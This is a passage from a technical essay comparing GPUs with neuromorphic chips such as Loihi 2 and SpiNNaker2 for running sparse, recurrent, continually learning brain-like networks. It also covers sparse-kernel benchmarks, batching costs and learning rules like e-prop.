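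Suppose a programmer removes a random half of 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits. The program then has to store the position of every remaining weight. If a position also takes 16 bits, the 500 weights and their positions need 16,000 bits, as much as the full matrix. Yin and Panda shortened each position to 4 bits by recording only the number of zeros since the previous remaining weight, which reduces the total to 10,000 bits. But the GPU then has to add up these gaps to work out where each weight belongs, and in their tests this took up to 40 per cent of the running time.

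Reading the weights is slow as well. GPU memory delivers data in long runs of neighbouring bytes, so a program that needs only a few scattered bytes wastes most of each delivery. Verhelst and colleagues plot the effect for an Nvidia A100. A dense calculation ran close to the chip's peak speed, while a version with scattered non-zeros ran well below even the lower limit set by memory bandwidth. Writing scattered results is slow too, because threads writing to the same part of on-chip memory have to take turns.

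Threads that run in lockstep also lose time when some of their inputs are active and others are not. Yin and Panda avoided this by giving all 32 threads in a group the same input, so the whole group either processes it or skips it.

Finally, the matrix units cannot use scattered weights. Many sparse programs therefore put the zeros back before multiplying, which saves memory reads but no arithmetic. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that when half the weights were zero, none of the existing programs for scattered weights beat ordinary dense multiplication on an H100.

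The combined loss can be large. In *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026) replaced one layer of a language model with a small dense part and a sparse part in which only 5 per cent of the weights remained. The new layer used less than half the memory of the original but ran 37 times slower. They used a general-purpose sparse routine on an older workstation GPU, and programs written specifically for sparse networks do much better.

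### How many blocks contain an active unit

Even a well-written program saves little if the GPU has to process units in blocks and the active ones are spread at random. If a fraction *p* of the units is active, the chance that a block of *n* units contains at least one of them is:

chance that a block is occupied = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1 per cent of units active, a block of 32 contains at least one active unit 27.5 per cent of the time, and a block of 128 does about 72 per cent of the time. A GPU that can skip only empty blocks of 32 therefore does 27.5 per cent of the work, a 3.6-fold reduction rather than the 100-fold reduction from skipping every inactive unit. With blocks of 128, it saves only about 28 per cent of the work.

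The same formula applies to a batch. If each of 32 inputs activates a random 1 per cent of the units, 27.5 per cent of the units are active for at least one input, and the GPU has to fetch their weights. A learner with a single stream of experience has a batch of one, so the GPU only has to fetch the weights of 1 per cent of the units at each step.

Missing connections are harder to exploit because a block of weights has two dimensions. A 16 by 16 block holds 256 weights, so if 5 per cent of the weights in a matrix remain, at random positions, only about two blocks in a million are empty.

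The saving returns if the active units are grouped together. If 128 of a layer's 12,800 units are active at random, they occupy about 72 of its 100 blocks of 128. If they are all in the same block, the GPU processes only that block and does 1 per cent of the work. Mixture-of-experts language models use this kind of grouping. Their designers divide a layer's units into groups called experts, and a small additional network, the router, picks a few experts for each input. The GPU then multiplies the complete matrices of those experts and skips the others. Verhelst and colleagues give these models as an example of a trend towards large models that are sparse from the start.

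This works best when the experts are large. Scholze and colleagues list designs with a million tiny experts among the algorithms that GPUs run poorly, but they argue for this claim without measuring it.

### What recent GPU programs achieve

Several groups have recently written faster sparse kernels (GPU programs that each perform one operation). Lu and colleagues packed most of the scattered weights into the 2:4 pattern, moved the surplus weights into empty slots elsewhere, and handled the last 1 per cent or so separately. Their kernel was the first to run faster than dense multiplication at 50 per cent sparsity on a GPU with HBM, though it was still slower on large batches. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) worked on sparse activity instead in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, and *SlideSparse* (2026) includes measurements of the 2:4 pattern. The table gives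 speeds relative to the dense version, so a figure below 1 means the sparse version was slower.

| Source | What is zero | GPU | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 95% of weights in the sparse part, scattered | Quadro RTX 6000 | 0.03 |
| Xia and colleagues | the same share, in blocks of 16 × 16 | Quadro RTX 6000 | 1.49 |
| Xia and colleagues | the same share, in blocks of 64 × 64 | Quadro RTX 6000 | 2.33 |
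| *SlideSparse* | 2 of every 4 weights | A100 | 1.16 (small batch) to 2.00 (large) |
| Yin and Panda | 50% of weights and 50% of activity, scattered | RTX A5000 | 1.49 on average |
| Yin and Panda | 70% of weights and 70% of activity, scattered | RTX A5000 | 2.19 on average |
| Cetin and colleagues | over 99% of activity in the feedforward layers | H100 | 1.21 for the whole model |

Yin and Panda's results are the most relevant to a brain-like learner because they combine both kinds of sparsity and process one input at a time. Including the positions, their program reads about 3.2 times fewer bytes than the dense version at 50 per cent sparsity and about 8.9 times fewer at 70 per cent. It achieved about half the speed-up those reductions would allow at 50 per cent, and about a quarter at 70 per cent. By Cannell's method, a brain-sized network would need 13 B200 GPUs if they could make scattered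 reads at full speed. If it fell short of full speed by the same factors as Yin and Panda's program, it would need about 30 to 50.

A modest change to the GPU could recover much of this. Yin and Panda designed a small circuit that decodes the positions, and a faster place to add up the results. They estimated that these would raise the average speed-up to 2.73 times at 50 per cent sparsity and 4.06 times at 70 per cent, with the circuit adding less than 0.1 per cent to the chip's area. Nobody has built the design, and the estimate comes from running the program on an ordinary GPU with the slow steps removed. Still, the result suggests that GPU makers could support sparse computation, if there were demand for it, without adopting a neuromorphic design.

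Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and Nvidia, obtained far sparser activity by penalising active units during training. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the average word activated fewer than 30 of the 5,632 units in each feedforward layer, with almost no loss of accuracy. Feedforward layers hold most of a language model's weights, yet the team's largest model ran only about 20 per cent faster and used 17 per cent less energy per word. The speedup and energy saving were limited partly because the GPU still has to multiply one of the three weight matrices in each feedforward layer in full to find which units are active. The model's other layers also stay dense, and the tests used large batches, on which dense multiplication is most efficient. In a brain-like network, the inputs to each layer would be sparse too, so finding the active units would take less computation.

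Language models are also a poor guide to how much sparsity a network can have, since most sparse versions start from a model trained without it. Lu and colleagues list results for a version of Llama with 7 billion weights, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.88 when researchers removed the least important half of the weights regardless of position, and to 11.3 when they had to follow the 2:4 pattern. Removing 70 per cent of the weights raised it to 68.8, which makes a model nearly useless.

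By Cannell's estimates, a brain-like network would need only about one in a thousand of the multiplications in a dense version. Verhelst and colleagues cite results in which special hardware for scattered data improved efficiency more than tenfold, but only when fewer than 0.39 per cent of the values were non-zero. Current AI models are usually much denser than this. A network as sparse as the brain might therefore benefit from special hardware even though today's language models would not.

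### Sparse networks on Loihi 2

*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) tests sparse coding, which describes an image as a combination of a few small patterns from a fixed set. Each unit in the network stands for one pattern at one place in the image. Units that match the image become active and inhibit others that would represent the same pixels. After many rounds only a few units remain active, and a threshold controls how many. This algorithm should suit a neuromorphic chip because it is recurrent and sparse, and its units need to communicate only with their neighbours.

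They ran 1,000 rounds on a single Loihi 2 chip and on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, using the same images and patterns. They had learned the patterns beforehand on other hardware. The patterns measured 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels. The stride is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions of a pattern. At stride 1, the patterns overlap heavily and each unit inhibits many others, while stride 2 produces fewer overlaps. The results below are for the lowest threshold.

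| Patterns and image | Loihi 2 time | GPU time | Loihi 2 dynamic energy | GPU dynamic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, stride 1, 100 × 100 pixels | 5,550 ms | 101 ms | 3.5 J | 15.1 J |
| 3 × 3, stride 1, 100 × 100 pixels | 1,377 ms | 105 ms | 1.1 J | 10.5 J |
| 5 × 5, stride 2, 400 × 400 pixels | 516 ms | 85 ms | 0.3 J | 16.6 J |
| 3 × 3, stride 2, full-size image | 205 ms | 100 ms | 0.5 J | 23.1 J |

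The GPU was faster in every case, by 55 times in the first row but only 2 times in the last. When Kasenbacher and colleagues made activity sparser by raising the threshold tenfold in the second set-up, Loihi 2's time fell from 1,377 to 848 milliseconds and its dynamic energy halved, while the GPU's time hardly changed. Loihi 2 used 4 to 89 times less dynamic energy than the GPU across all the set-ups and both thresholds. But its reconstructed images were often less accurate, probably because it calculates with whole numbers of limited precision.

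The GPU took about as long on a small image as on a large one, which suggests that it was mostly idle and spent much of each round starting the next calculation. A better program might have made it even faster.

Measuring only dynamic energy also favors slow chips, because it leaves out idle power and the host computer's power, which add up over a longer run. In the first row, each watt of idle power would add more than 5 joules to Loihi 2's run, which is more than its dynamic energy, but only 0.1 joules to the GPU's. In the last row, each watt would add only 0.2 joules to Loihi 2's run, so its advantage there is much less sensitive to idle power.

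*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* reports that Loihi 2 removed noise from speech faster and with less energy than a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU for robots and other devices. The speech was processed as it arrived, in short frames, one every 8 milliseconds. The researchers removed 90 per cent of the weights from a recurrent network and made its activity sparse before running it on Loihi 2. The Jetson ran a smaller dense network of equal quality. Loihi 2 responded 42 times faster and used 149 times less energy per frame than the Jetson, which processed ten frames at a time.

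Sparsity itself explains little of this advantage. Removing weights lowers a network's quality, so the sparse network had to be larger, which limited the saving to half of the dense network's multiplications. The sparse network also used 8-bit weights, while the Jetson used 32-bit numbers because the researchers' 8-bit version ran no faster on that device. The rest of the advantage comes mainly from running one small network on one stream, which leaves most of a GPU idle. When the Jetson processed 256 recordings together, it handled 68 times as many per second as Loihi 2 and used about 1/32 as much energy per recording.

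The 149-fold advantage also assumes that the next frame is always ready. In live use, a chip finishes each frame early and draws idle power while it waits for the next. The researchers calculated that Loihi 2 would then use 1,128 microjoules per frame, nearly all of it while waiting, compared with 13 at full speed. Its advantage over the Jetson would shrink to about threefold, which would still be useful in a hearing aid but is a much weaker argument for special hardware.

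### Could the brain's sparsity fit into blocks?

The order in which a network's units are stored does not affect its results, so programmers can place units that tend to be active together next to each other. Cetin and colleagues note that in language models the sets of active units overlap strongly within a passage of text. If Byrnes is right that groups of about 100 neurons in the brain act as one unit, brain activity already comes in blocks of a convenient size for a GPU.

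If the connections are scattered, though, fitting them into blocks means changing the network. Xia and colleagues found that a language model performs much better if it learns with blocks from the beginning than if they are imposed afterwards. They took a model with a billion weights that had learned with scattered connections and compressed it to half its size. Its perplexity was 14.1 when they could keep any weights, but almost 1,500 when they had to keep whole blocks of 16 × 16. A model that had learned with such blocks reached 17.0 at the same size. Larger models also tolerated larger blocks, which GPUs process faster.

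This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to run brain-like algorithms on GPUs, but it does not show that blocks can replace scattered connections. A version with no sparse part reached 17.9, so the blocks contributed little and the small dense part accounted for most of the performance.

Scattered activity may also be useful in itself. A layer of 1,024 units with 10 active can form about 3 × 10²³ combinations. If the active units must all be in one block of 32, there are only 32 blocks to choose from, and all other differences must come from the units within the block. A brain might need the larger number of combinations to keep similar memories apart, so that learning one does not overwrite another. A system that never stops learning would also keep changing which units work together, so the program would have to regroup them repeatedly.

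Blocks therefore look workable for an algorithm designed around them, with some loss of quality that nobody has measured for a brain-like learner. An algorithm that needs scattered activity could still run on GPUs with a single stream by skipping the weights of silent units, as Yin and Panda's program does, but it would lose part of the saving. Simulations of brain tissue can adapt least, because their wiring has to match the biology.

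## Recurrent and event-driven computation on a single stream of experience

Recurrence is difficult for a GPU even when a network has no sparsity at all, because the state of a recurrent network at each step depends on its state at the step before:

*h*(t) = *f*(*h*(t−1), *x*(t))

Here *x* is the input, *h* is the values the network carries forward, and *f* is the rule that updates them. The network cannot start step 1,000 until it has finished step 999, no matter how many processors are free. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, points out that a long chain of small steps cannot keep the roughly 10,000 arithmetic cores of a modern GPU busy. He thinks this is why transformers, the networks behind today's language models, replaced recurrent networks after about 2018. A transformer can process every word of a text at once during training.

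Each step also has a fixed overhead, because the GPU has to start a program, wait for all its cores to finish, and pass the new state between them. In a small network, this takes longer than the arithmetic.

An AI that runs in real time can tolerate a GPU's delays. At 100 steps a second, the rate Cannell assumed for a brain-sized network, each step lasts 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for a GPU to start hundreds of small programs. The delays become a real limit if a developer wants the AI to gain experience faster than a person does. To get through 20 years of experience in a month, the AI would have to run at 240 times real time, which leaves about 42 microseconds per step. Reading 10 GB of weights at each step would then take the memory bandwidth of 30 B200 GPUs, and these would have to exchange results within every step.

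### What batching is worth

A network with one stream of input also has a batch size of one, which keeps its arithmetic intensity low. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, give the arithmetic intensity for a matrix of *h* × *h* weights and a batch of *b* inputs, with two bytes per number:

intensity = 2*h*²*b* / (2*h*² + 4*hb*)

The numerator counts operations, and the denominator counts the bytes for the weights, inputs and outputs. If *h* is 4,096, one input gives an intensity of about 1, as in the earlier H100 example. With 100 inputs, the GPU reads each weight once and uses it 100 times, so the intensity rises to about 95, enough for an H100 to run at a third of its peak speed.

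Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a brain-like AI, each with 10 GB of weights and taking 100 steps a second. As long as the copies have the same weights, a GPU can read those weights once per step for all of them. This takes 1,000 GB a second, an eighth of what one B200 can read. But if each copy keeps learning from its own experience, their weights soon differ. The GPUs then have to read 100 sets of weights at every step, or 100,000 GB a second, which takes 13 B200s. Storage rises from 10 GB to 1,000 GB, and the GPUs also have to write the changed weights back to memory.

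Needing thirteen GPUs instead of one is a serious cost for a business, but each GPU can still run about eight separate learners. Byrnes already assumed a batch size of one when estimating that one gaming card could run a human-level AI. Losing the benefit of batching therefore makes a large population of AIs more expensive, but it doesn't increase the hardware that a single AI needs.

### How learners could share their weights

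The simplest solution is to stop most copies from learning. A company could let one AI learn a trade, then freeze its weights and run thousands of copies that share them. Each copy would still have its own recurrent state, which is usually far smaller than the weights. This would let it remember the current conversation, but it would never get better at the job.

The copies could also pool what they learn by contributing updates to one shared set of weights, much as GPUs do when they train a large model together. A developer might prefer this anyway, since every copy would benefit from the others' experience. Pooling works less well when the experience is private or when the right response varies from place to place.

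A third option is to delay the updates. In test-time training, a small part of a network's weights keeps learning while the network reads its input. Zhang and colleagues found that systems of this kind often ran at less than 5 per cent of a GPU's peak speed, because they updated these weights after every 16 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Updating only after a chunk of at least 2,048 tokens raised this to as much as 70 per cent on an A100. *METTA* (2026), which uses the same method in reinforcement learning, explains that if every update in a chunk starts from the same weights, the updates no longer depend on each other and the GPU can compute them in parallel.

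When weight updates are delayed, the network processes each chunk with weights that contain nothing it has learned from that chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) and *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) both describe this problem. Zhang and colleagues compensate for it with attention, which lets the network look back directly at recent tokens. A brain-like learner could perhaps hold recent events in its recurrent state and change its weights later, since 2,048 steps last only about 20 seconds at 100 steps a second. But it would still have to choose each action before its next input arrived, so only the learning could be done in batches.

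Finally, an engineer can store what each copy has learned separately from the weights they share. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If the changes to it are simple enough, the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, can represent them with 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Engineers already customise language models this way, using a method called low-rank adaptation. For 100 learners, the GPU would read the shared matrix once and then 100 small differences, which together are 78 per cent of its size. It would read 1.8 times as much as for identical copies, compared with 100 times as much if each learner had a full set of weights. Differences this small might capture a user's habits, but they might not capture years of separate experience. If Byrnes is right that a learner keeps track of a vast number of weak hypotheses, many small changes would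 be spread across the whole network.

### The same layers on SpiNNaker2 and on GPUs

The most direct evidence on batching comes from Scholze and colleagues, who ran individual layers of ordinary neural networks on SpiNNaker2, an Nvidia A100 and a Jetson Orin Nano, all using 8-bit numbers. Each chip multiplied two of the benchmark's weight matrices both by a single input vector and by a batch of 512, so the difference between the two results comes almost entirely from batching.

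| Weights | Inputs | SpiNNaker2 | A100 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 64 | 1 | 0.064 mJ, 0.111 ms | 1.332 mJ, 0.012 ms | 1.019 mJ, 0.327 ms |
| 512 × 64 | 512 | 2.429 mJ, 3.971 ms | 1.590 mJ, 0.015 ms | 1.165 mJ, 0.347 ms |
| 3,072 × 768 | 1 | 0.755 mJ, 0.944 ms | 2.648 mJ, 0.024 ms | 1.494 mJ, 0.403 ms |
| 3,072 × 768 | 512 | 17.073 mJ, 24.501 ms | 4.176 mJ, 0.034 ms | 7.998 mJ, 0.974 ms |

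With one input and the small matrix, SpiNNaker2 used 21 times less energy than the A100, though it took 9 times as long. With 512 inputs and the large matrix, the A100 used 4 times less energy and was 720 times faster.

Scholze and colleagues measured the A100's single-input figures with a batch of 17, because its software could not run these layers with fewer inputs. SpiNNaker2 always processes inputs to such layers in multiples of four. Scholze and colleagues do not state whether they divided the results by the batch size. If the figures are totals, the 21-fold advantage is a fair estimate for one stream, because a single learner would still have to run the whole batch. That advantage would fall to about fivefold if both batches were full.

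The Jetson is the better comparison because it had no minimum batch. On the small layer, SpiNNaker2 used one-sixteenth of the Jetson's energy and was three times as fast. On the larger layer, SpiNNaker2 used half the energy but took more than twice as long.

SpiNNaker2's advantage on small layers comes from its low power use. An A100 can read the small matrix from memory in about 0.02 microseconds, but the layer took 12 microseconds. The GPU spent nearly all of that time starting up, waiting or finishing, while drawing 107 watts, compared with SpiNNaker2's 0.6 watts. This advantage disappears when the chips are fully occupied with dense arithmetic. Scholze and colleagues measured 2.1 to 2.8 trillion operations per joule on SpiNNaker2, and they list the Jetson at 2.7 trillion.

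The benchmark is somewhat unfavourable to SpiNNaker2 because the chip loaded the weights from its slow external memory for each layer. With 512 inputs, these transfers took up most of the time. A small recurrent network can avoid them by keeping its weights in SRAM from one step to the next. The test also left out sparse activity, which the chip's designers regard as its main strength.

### Small recurrent networks on SpiNNaker2

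Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip*, tested a recurrent network with sparse activity. They started from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard design that learns how much of its old state to keep at each step. In their event-based version, a unit sends its value to the others only when its state reaches a threshold, and then subtracts the threshold from its state. They also removed 95 per cent of the weights so that the network would fit in the chip's SRAM.

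Text prediction was equally accurate on both chips, with a perplexity of 81.4. SpiNNaker2 used 65 millijoules per inference, and the A100 used 1.19 joules, 18 times as much. But SpiNNaker2 took 170 milliseconds per inference, more than 8 times as long as the A100, which took 20 milliseconds.

SpiNNaker2's energy advantage depends on running only one stream. In the same paper, Nazeer and colleagues tested a smaller event-based network that recognises hand gestures. SpiNNaker2 used 0.023 joules per input whether it processed one input or six. The A100 used 0.067 joules for one input but only 0.011 per input for six, because it drew 61 watts either way and finished six inputs in about the same time as one. Three streams would be enough for the A100 to match SpiNNaker2 on this task. On the language model, it would need about 18, assuming it could process them in the same time as one.

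A live stream also has quiet periods, which suit event-driven computation. Scholze and colleagues tested this with a spiking network that recognises gestures from a camera whose pixels report only changes in brightness. Each SpiNNaker2 core ran at its higher voltage and speed only when many spikes had arrived in the previous millisecond. Processing one second of camera data took 0.74 joules, 28 per cent less than when the cores ran at the higher setting throughout. They did not run the network on a GPU, but they give the baseline power of an Nvidia V100 as 44 watts, so one used only for this camera would consume about 44 joules a second before doing any work.

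Some of the most striking results for SpiNNaker2 come from comparisons with weak GPU baselines. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nourse and Quinn (2026) built a ring of spiking neurons that pass activity from one to the next, a pattern that could control a robot's legs. SpiNNaker2 took 5 to 12 microseconds per step, while an RTX 4070 gaming GPU took 2.4 milliseconds. For 150 steps, SpiNNaker2 used less than 1 millijoule and the GPU used 15 to 18 joules.

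Those figures leave out the energy used to load the network onto the chip and read back the results, which Nourse and Quinn measured separately. These steps took 10 to 100 times more energy on SpiNNaker2 than on the GPU or an ordinary processor, and in such a short test they used more energy than the computation. This overhead would matter much less for a robot that loaded its network once and ran it all day.

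*Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (Arfa, Vogginger and Mayr, 2025) tested networks on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum. The networks had learned on other hardware to estimate the value of each possible action. SpiNNaker2 used 24 times less energy than a GTX 1650, a cheap GPU from 2019, on the first task and 32 times less on the second. The reported times were roughly the same for both chips, at 20 to 44 milliseconds. Arfa and colleagues label these figures as covering a whole episode, but an episode can last 200 decisions or more, and the reported times are only long enough for one.

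The GPU timings in the two studies are similar. The GTX 1650 needed about 2 milliseconds for each time step of a network with fewer than 5,000 weights, and the much more powerful RTX 4070 needed 2.4 milliseconds, whether the ring had 4 neurons or 512. Since neither the GPU nor the size of the network made much difference, software overhead probably took most of the time. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they did not optimise their code for each device. In Scholze and colleagues' benchmark, the A100 completed a larger layer in 12 microseconds, so a well-written GPU program could probably close much of the gap in speed. It would also use less energy, but the GPU's idle power would still be a disadvantage.

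### Computing many steps at once

Some recurrent networks avoid the wait between steps altogether. If the update only multiplies the old state and adds the input, two steps combine into one of the same form:

*h*₁ = *a*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁

*h*₂ = *a*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

A GPU can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, processes 1,024 steps in about 10 rounds. State-space models, such as the language model Mamba, use a linear recurrence so that they can be trained this way.

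A linear recurrence is less capable, however. One simple test is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that single-layer non-linear networks solved it perfectly, while Mamba2 scored 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. A brain-like algorithm that must track a changing situation may therefore need a non-linear recurrence. Spiking neurons are non-linear too, since they reset when they fire.

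Danieli and colleagues at Apple also found a way to train non-linear networks in parallel. Their program starts with a guess for the state at every step and computes how far each guess is from the state implied by the previous one. It then replaces the recurrence with a linear approximation, corrects all the guesses with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three rounds were enough for their networks. The method was up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step program. This let them train language models with 7 billion weights, which predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer but not as well as Mamba2.

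Keeping the amount of computation practical required preventing units from influencing each other within the recurrence. Each unit uses only its own previous state, and separate layers mix the units afterwards. If 1,000 units all affected each other, combining two steps would take a billion multiplications, while computing one step takes about a million. The brain's loops run between different neurons, so this restriction removes much of what makes a network brain-like. Approximate methods can relax it. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports speed-ups of about tenfold on ordinary GRUs, whose units do influence each other, although one of the methods it tested gave no benefit. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) applies a similar approach one chunk at a time.

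Gonzalez proved that the number of rounds the method needs depends on the network's stability. If small disturbances to the state die away, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If disturbances grow, as in a chaotic system, the method needs too many rounds to be worth using.

Spiking networks need their own solutions because their neurons reset after firing. *Parallel Training in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the reset with a form of decay that has a similar effect. On sequences of 16,000 steps, the new neurons trained 25.6 times faster than an earlier design for parallel training. *Bullet Trains* (2026) keeps the exact reset and processes input spikes with a parallel scan, but it limits in advance how many spikes each neuron can output. If a neuron reaches the limit, some of its input may go unprocessed.

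All these methods need the whole sequence of inputs before they start. They are useful for training on recordings, and a brain-like AI could use them to replay a day's experience at high speed. They can't help it act in the world, because its next input does not exist yet and may depend on what it does now. Even on a recording, if a learner changes its weights after every step, those weights become part of the recurrence. Zhang and colleagues note that when such updates are non-linear, a GPU can work in parallel only within a chunk of the sequence, which again means delaying the updates.

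### Keeping the weights on the chip

A live learner with a non-linear recurrence has to take one step at a time, so engineers can speed it up only by making each step faster. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) does this by loading the recurrent weights into the GPU's SRAM and registers (the small memories inside its arithmetic circuits) and keeping them there for the whole sequence. An H100 reads its SRAM at about 33 trillion bytes a second, roughly ten times as fast as its HBM. The FlashRNN programs ran up to 50 times faster than a plain version in PyTorch, the software library that Nourse and Quinn used for their GPU tests. The method works for any recurrence and doesn't need future inputs.

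Training was still slow compared with a transformer. A recurrent language model with 164 million weights took 5.9 hours to train on eight H100s, while a transformer of the same size took 2.9 hours and predicted text better. The recurrent model's units were divided into 12 separate groups. When all the units in a layer could influence each other, training took 9.9 hours.

On-chip memory size limits what this method can do. An H100 has about 34 MB of SRAM next to its cores and the same amount in registers. SpiNNaker2 has about 20 MB of SRAM and Loihi 2 has 31 MB, so a network that fits on either chip should also fit inside an H100. The GPU doesn't have to keep fetching such a network's weights from HBM, even with a batch size of one. The neuromorphic chip's remaining advantage is that it draws a watt or two, while the GPU draws about a hundred.

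Larger networks need more SRAM than a GPU has, and some companies already sell chips designed around SRAM. Groq's accelerator and IBM's NorthPole fall between GPUs and neuromorphic chips. They spread their memory among their processing units, as a neuromorphic chip does, but they run dense arithmetic in a planned order rather than computing when messages arrive. Scholze and colleagues list Groq's chip at 820 trillion operations per second for 300 watts, and NorthPole at 200 trillion for 74 watts. Both come to about 2.7 trillion operations per joule, close to SpiNNaker2's best result.

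These accelerators suit non-linear recurrence well because they can read the same weights at every step without accessing external memory. Their main drawback is the number of chips needed. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM, so 10 GB of weights would take 44 of them. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 GB, which could hold that network, but Byrnes's corrected figure of 100 GB would take three. Dense arithmetic also wastes computation on silent units, and NorthPole was designed to run trained networks, not to change their weights. For a recurrent network that is fairly dense and does not need to learn all the time, a developer would have little reason to choose a neuromorphic chip over one of these accelerators.

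## Learning on the chip: local rules compared with backpropagation

Most of the networks compared so far were already trained when they were timed. A chip needs only a network's weights and the current state of each unit to run it, but to train it, the chip must also work out how much each weight contributed to the network's errors. In a recurrent network, the cause of an error may be many steps back. Training methods differ in how much of that history they store, which largely determines what kind of chip suits them.

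### Backpropagation through time

Nearly all AI developers train networks with backpropagation. The training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are, then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a recurrent network, the program uses backpropagation through time (BPTT), which treats every time step as another layer with the same weights. It runs the network forwards through the whole sequence, stores the state of every unit at every step, and then works back from the last step to the first.

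The stored states take up more memory the longer the sequence lasts. In *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*, Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues (2022) counted the values stored for a small speech network with 80 inputs, 120 recurrent neurons and 12 outputs. BPTT adds 452 numbers, or about 1.8 kB, at every step. A one-second recording of 100 steps therefore adds 181 kB, more than the SRAM of one SpiNNaker2 core. An hour would add 650 MB and a day 15.6 GB, while the network's 25,000 weights take up only 100 kB. Cutting the sequence into chunks saves memory, but the network then can't learn from connections between events in different chunks.

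Real-time recurrent learning computes exact gradients without going back through earlier time steps. Instead, it carries forward a record of how every weight has affected every neuron so far. For *N* neurons, the record holds about *N*³ numbers, and updating it takes about *N*⁴ operations per step. With just 120 neurons, that is 1.7 million numbers and 207 million operations. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that need less memory and computation, and the brain offers some hints about how to design them.

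### Local learning rules

A local learning rule changes a synapse using only information available at that synapse. The best-known example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron spikes shortly before the receiving neuron and weakens it if the sending neuron spikes shortly after. The rule therefore strengthens connections that may have helped cause a spike, whether or not the spike was useful.

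Three-factor rules add that information. As Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, explain, the activity of the two neurons only makes a synapse eligible for change. An additional signal, such as a release of dopamine in the brain, then determines the actual change. Since a reward often arrives late, the synapse keeps a fading record of its recent activity, called an eligibility trace. The usual rule is:

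Δ*w* = η · δ · *e*

Here Δ*w* is the change in the weight, η is the learning rate, δ is how much better the reward was than expected, and *e* is the eligibility trace. Loihi 2 has dedicated support for such rules, while SpiNNaker2 runs them in software.

This rule's weakness is that every synapse receives the same δ. If the network as a whole does well, synapses that hurt its performance are strengthened along with those that helped, and it takes a great many trials to tell them apart. *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec, Scherr and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting noise as a severe limit on what such rules can learn.

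### How e-prop works

Bellec and colleagues proposed e-prop, short for eligibility propagation, which gives each neuron its own learning signal. For a single synapse, the update is:

Δ*w* = −η · Σₜ *L*(t) · *e*(t)

*L*(t) is the learning signal of the receiving neuron. The program multiplies the error at each output by a weight that links this neuron to that output, and adds up the results. For a simple leaky neuron, the eligibility trace is the product of two numbers:

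*e*(t) = ψ(t) · *p*(t), with *p*(t+1) = λ · *p*(t) + *s*(t)

*p* is a record of the sender's spikes *s* that decays at the same rate λ as the neuron's potential. The factor ψ measures how close the receiving neuron is to firing. For a threshold of 1, Bellec and colleagues set ψ to 0.3 × (1 − |*v* − 1|), or to zero if that is negative.

Suppose λ is 0.9, η is 0.1 and the sender spikes at step 0.

1. The memory *p* is 1 at step 1, 0.9 at step 2 and 0.81 at step 3.
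2. At step 3 the receiving neuron's potential is 0.8, so ψ is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The trace is 0.24 × 0.81, or about 0.194.
3. The network's output at that moment is 0.5 too low, and the link from this neuron to the output has a weight of 1. The learning signal is therefore −0.5.
4. The weight changes by −0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.194, an increase of about 0.0097.

The sender's next spike will push the receiving neuron slightly closer to its threshold, which should raise the output. If the potential had been 0 instead of 0.8, ψ would have been 0 and the weight would have stayed the same, because a slightly stronger synapse could not have made the neuron fire.

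E-prop does this calculation without going back to earlier states, but it leaves out the errors a spike may cause later by affecting other neurons. Bellec and colleagues tested how much this omission matters on a task taken from rodent experiments. The network received a series of cues on its left and right, and then had to turn towards the side with more cues. It received a learning signal only in the last 150 milliseconds of a 2.25-second trial, about a second after the last cue. E-prop learned the task only slightly more slowly than BPTT. It needed some neurons whose threshold rises after each spike and slowly returns to normal, because their eligibility traces last long enough to bridge the gap between the cues and the learning signal.

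E-prop also came close to BPTT at recognising speech sounds, and it learned to play two Atari games, *Pong* and *Fishing Derby*. But when Bellec and colleagues placed extra layers between the recurrent network and its outputs, the standard version of e-prop could no longer learn the rodent task, while BPTT still could. Modern AI models have dozens of layers, so e-prop may not work as well at a larger scale.

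### A trace for every synapse

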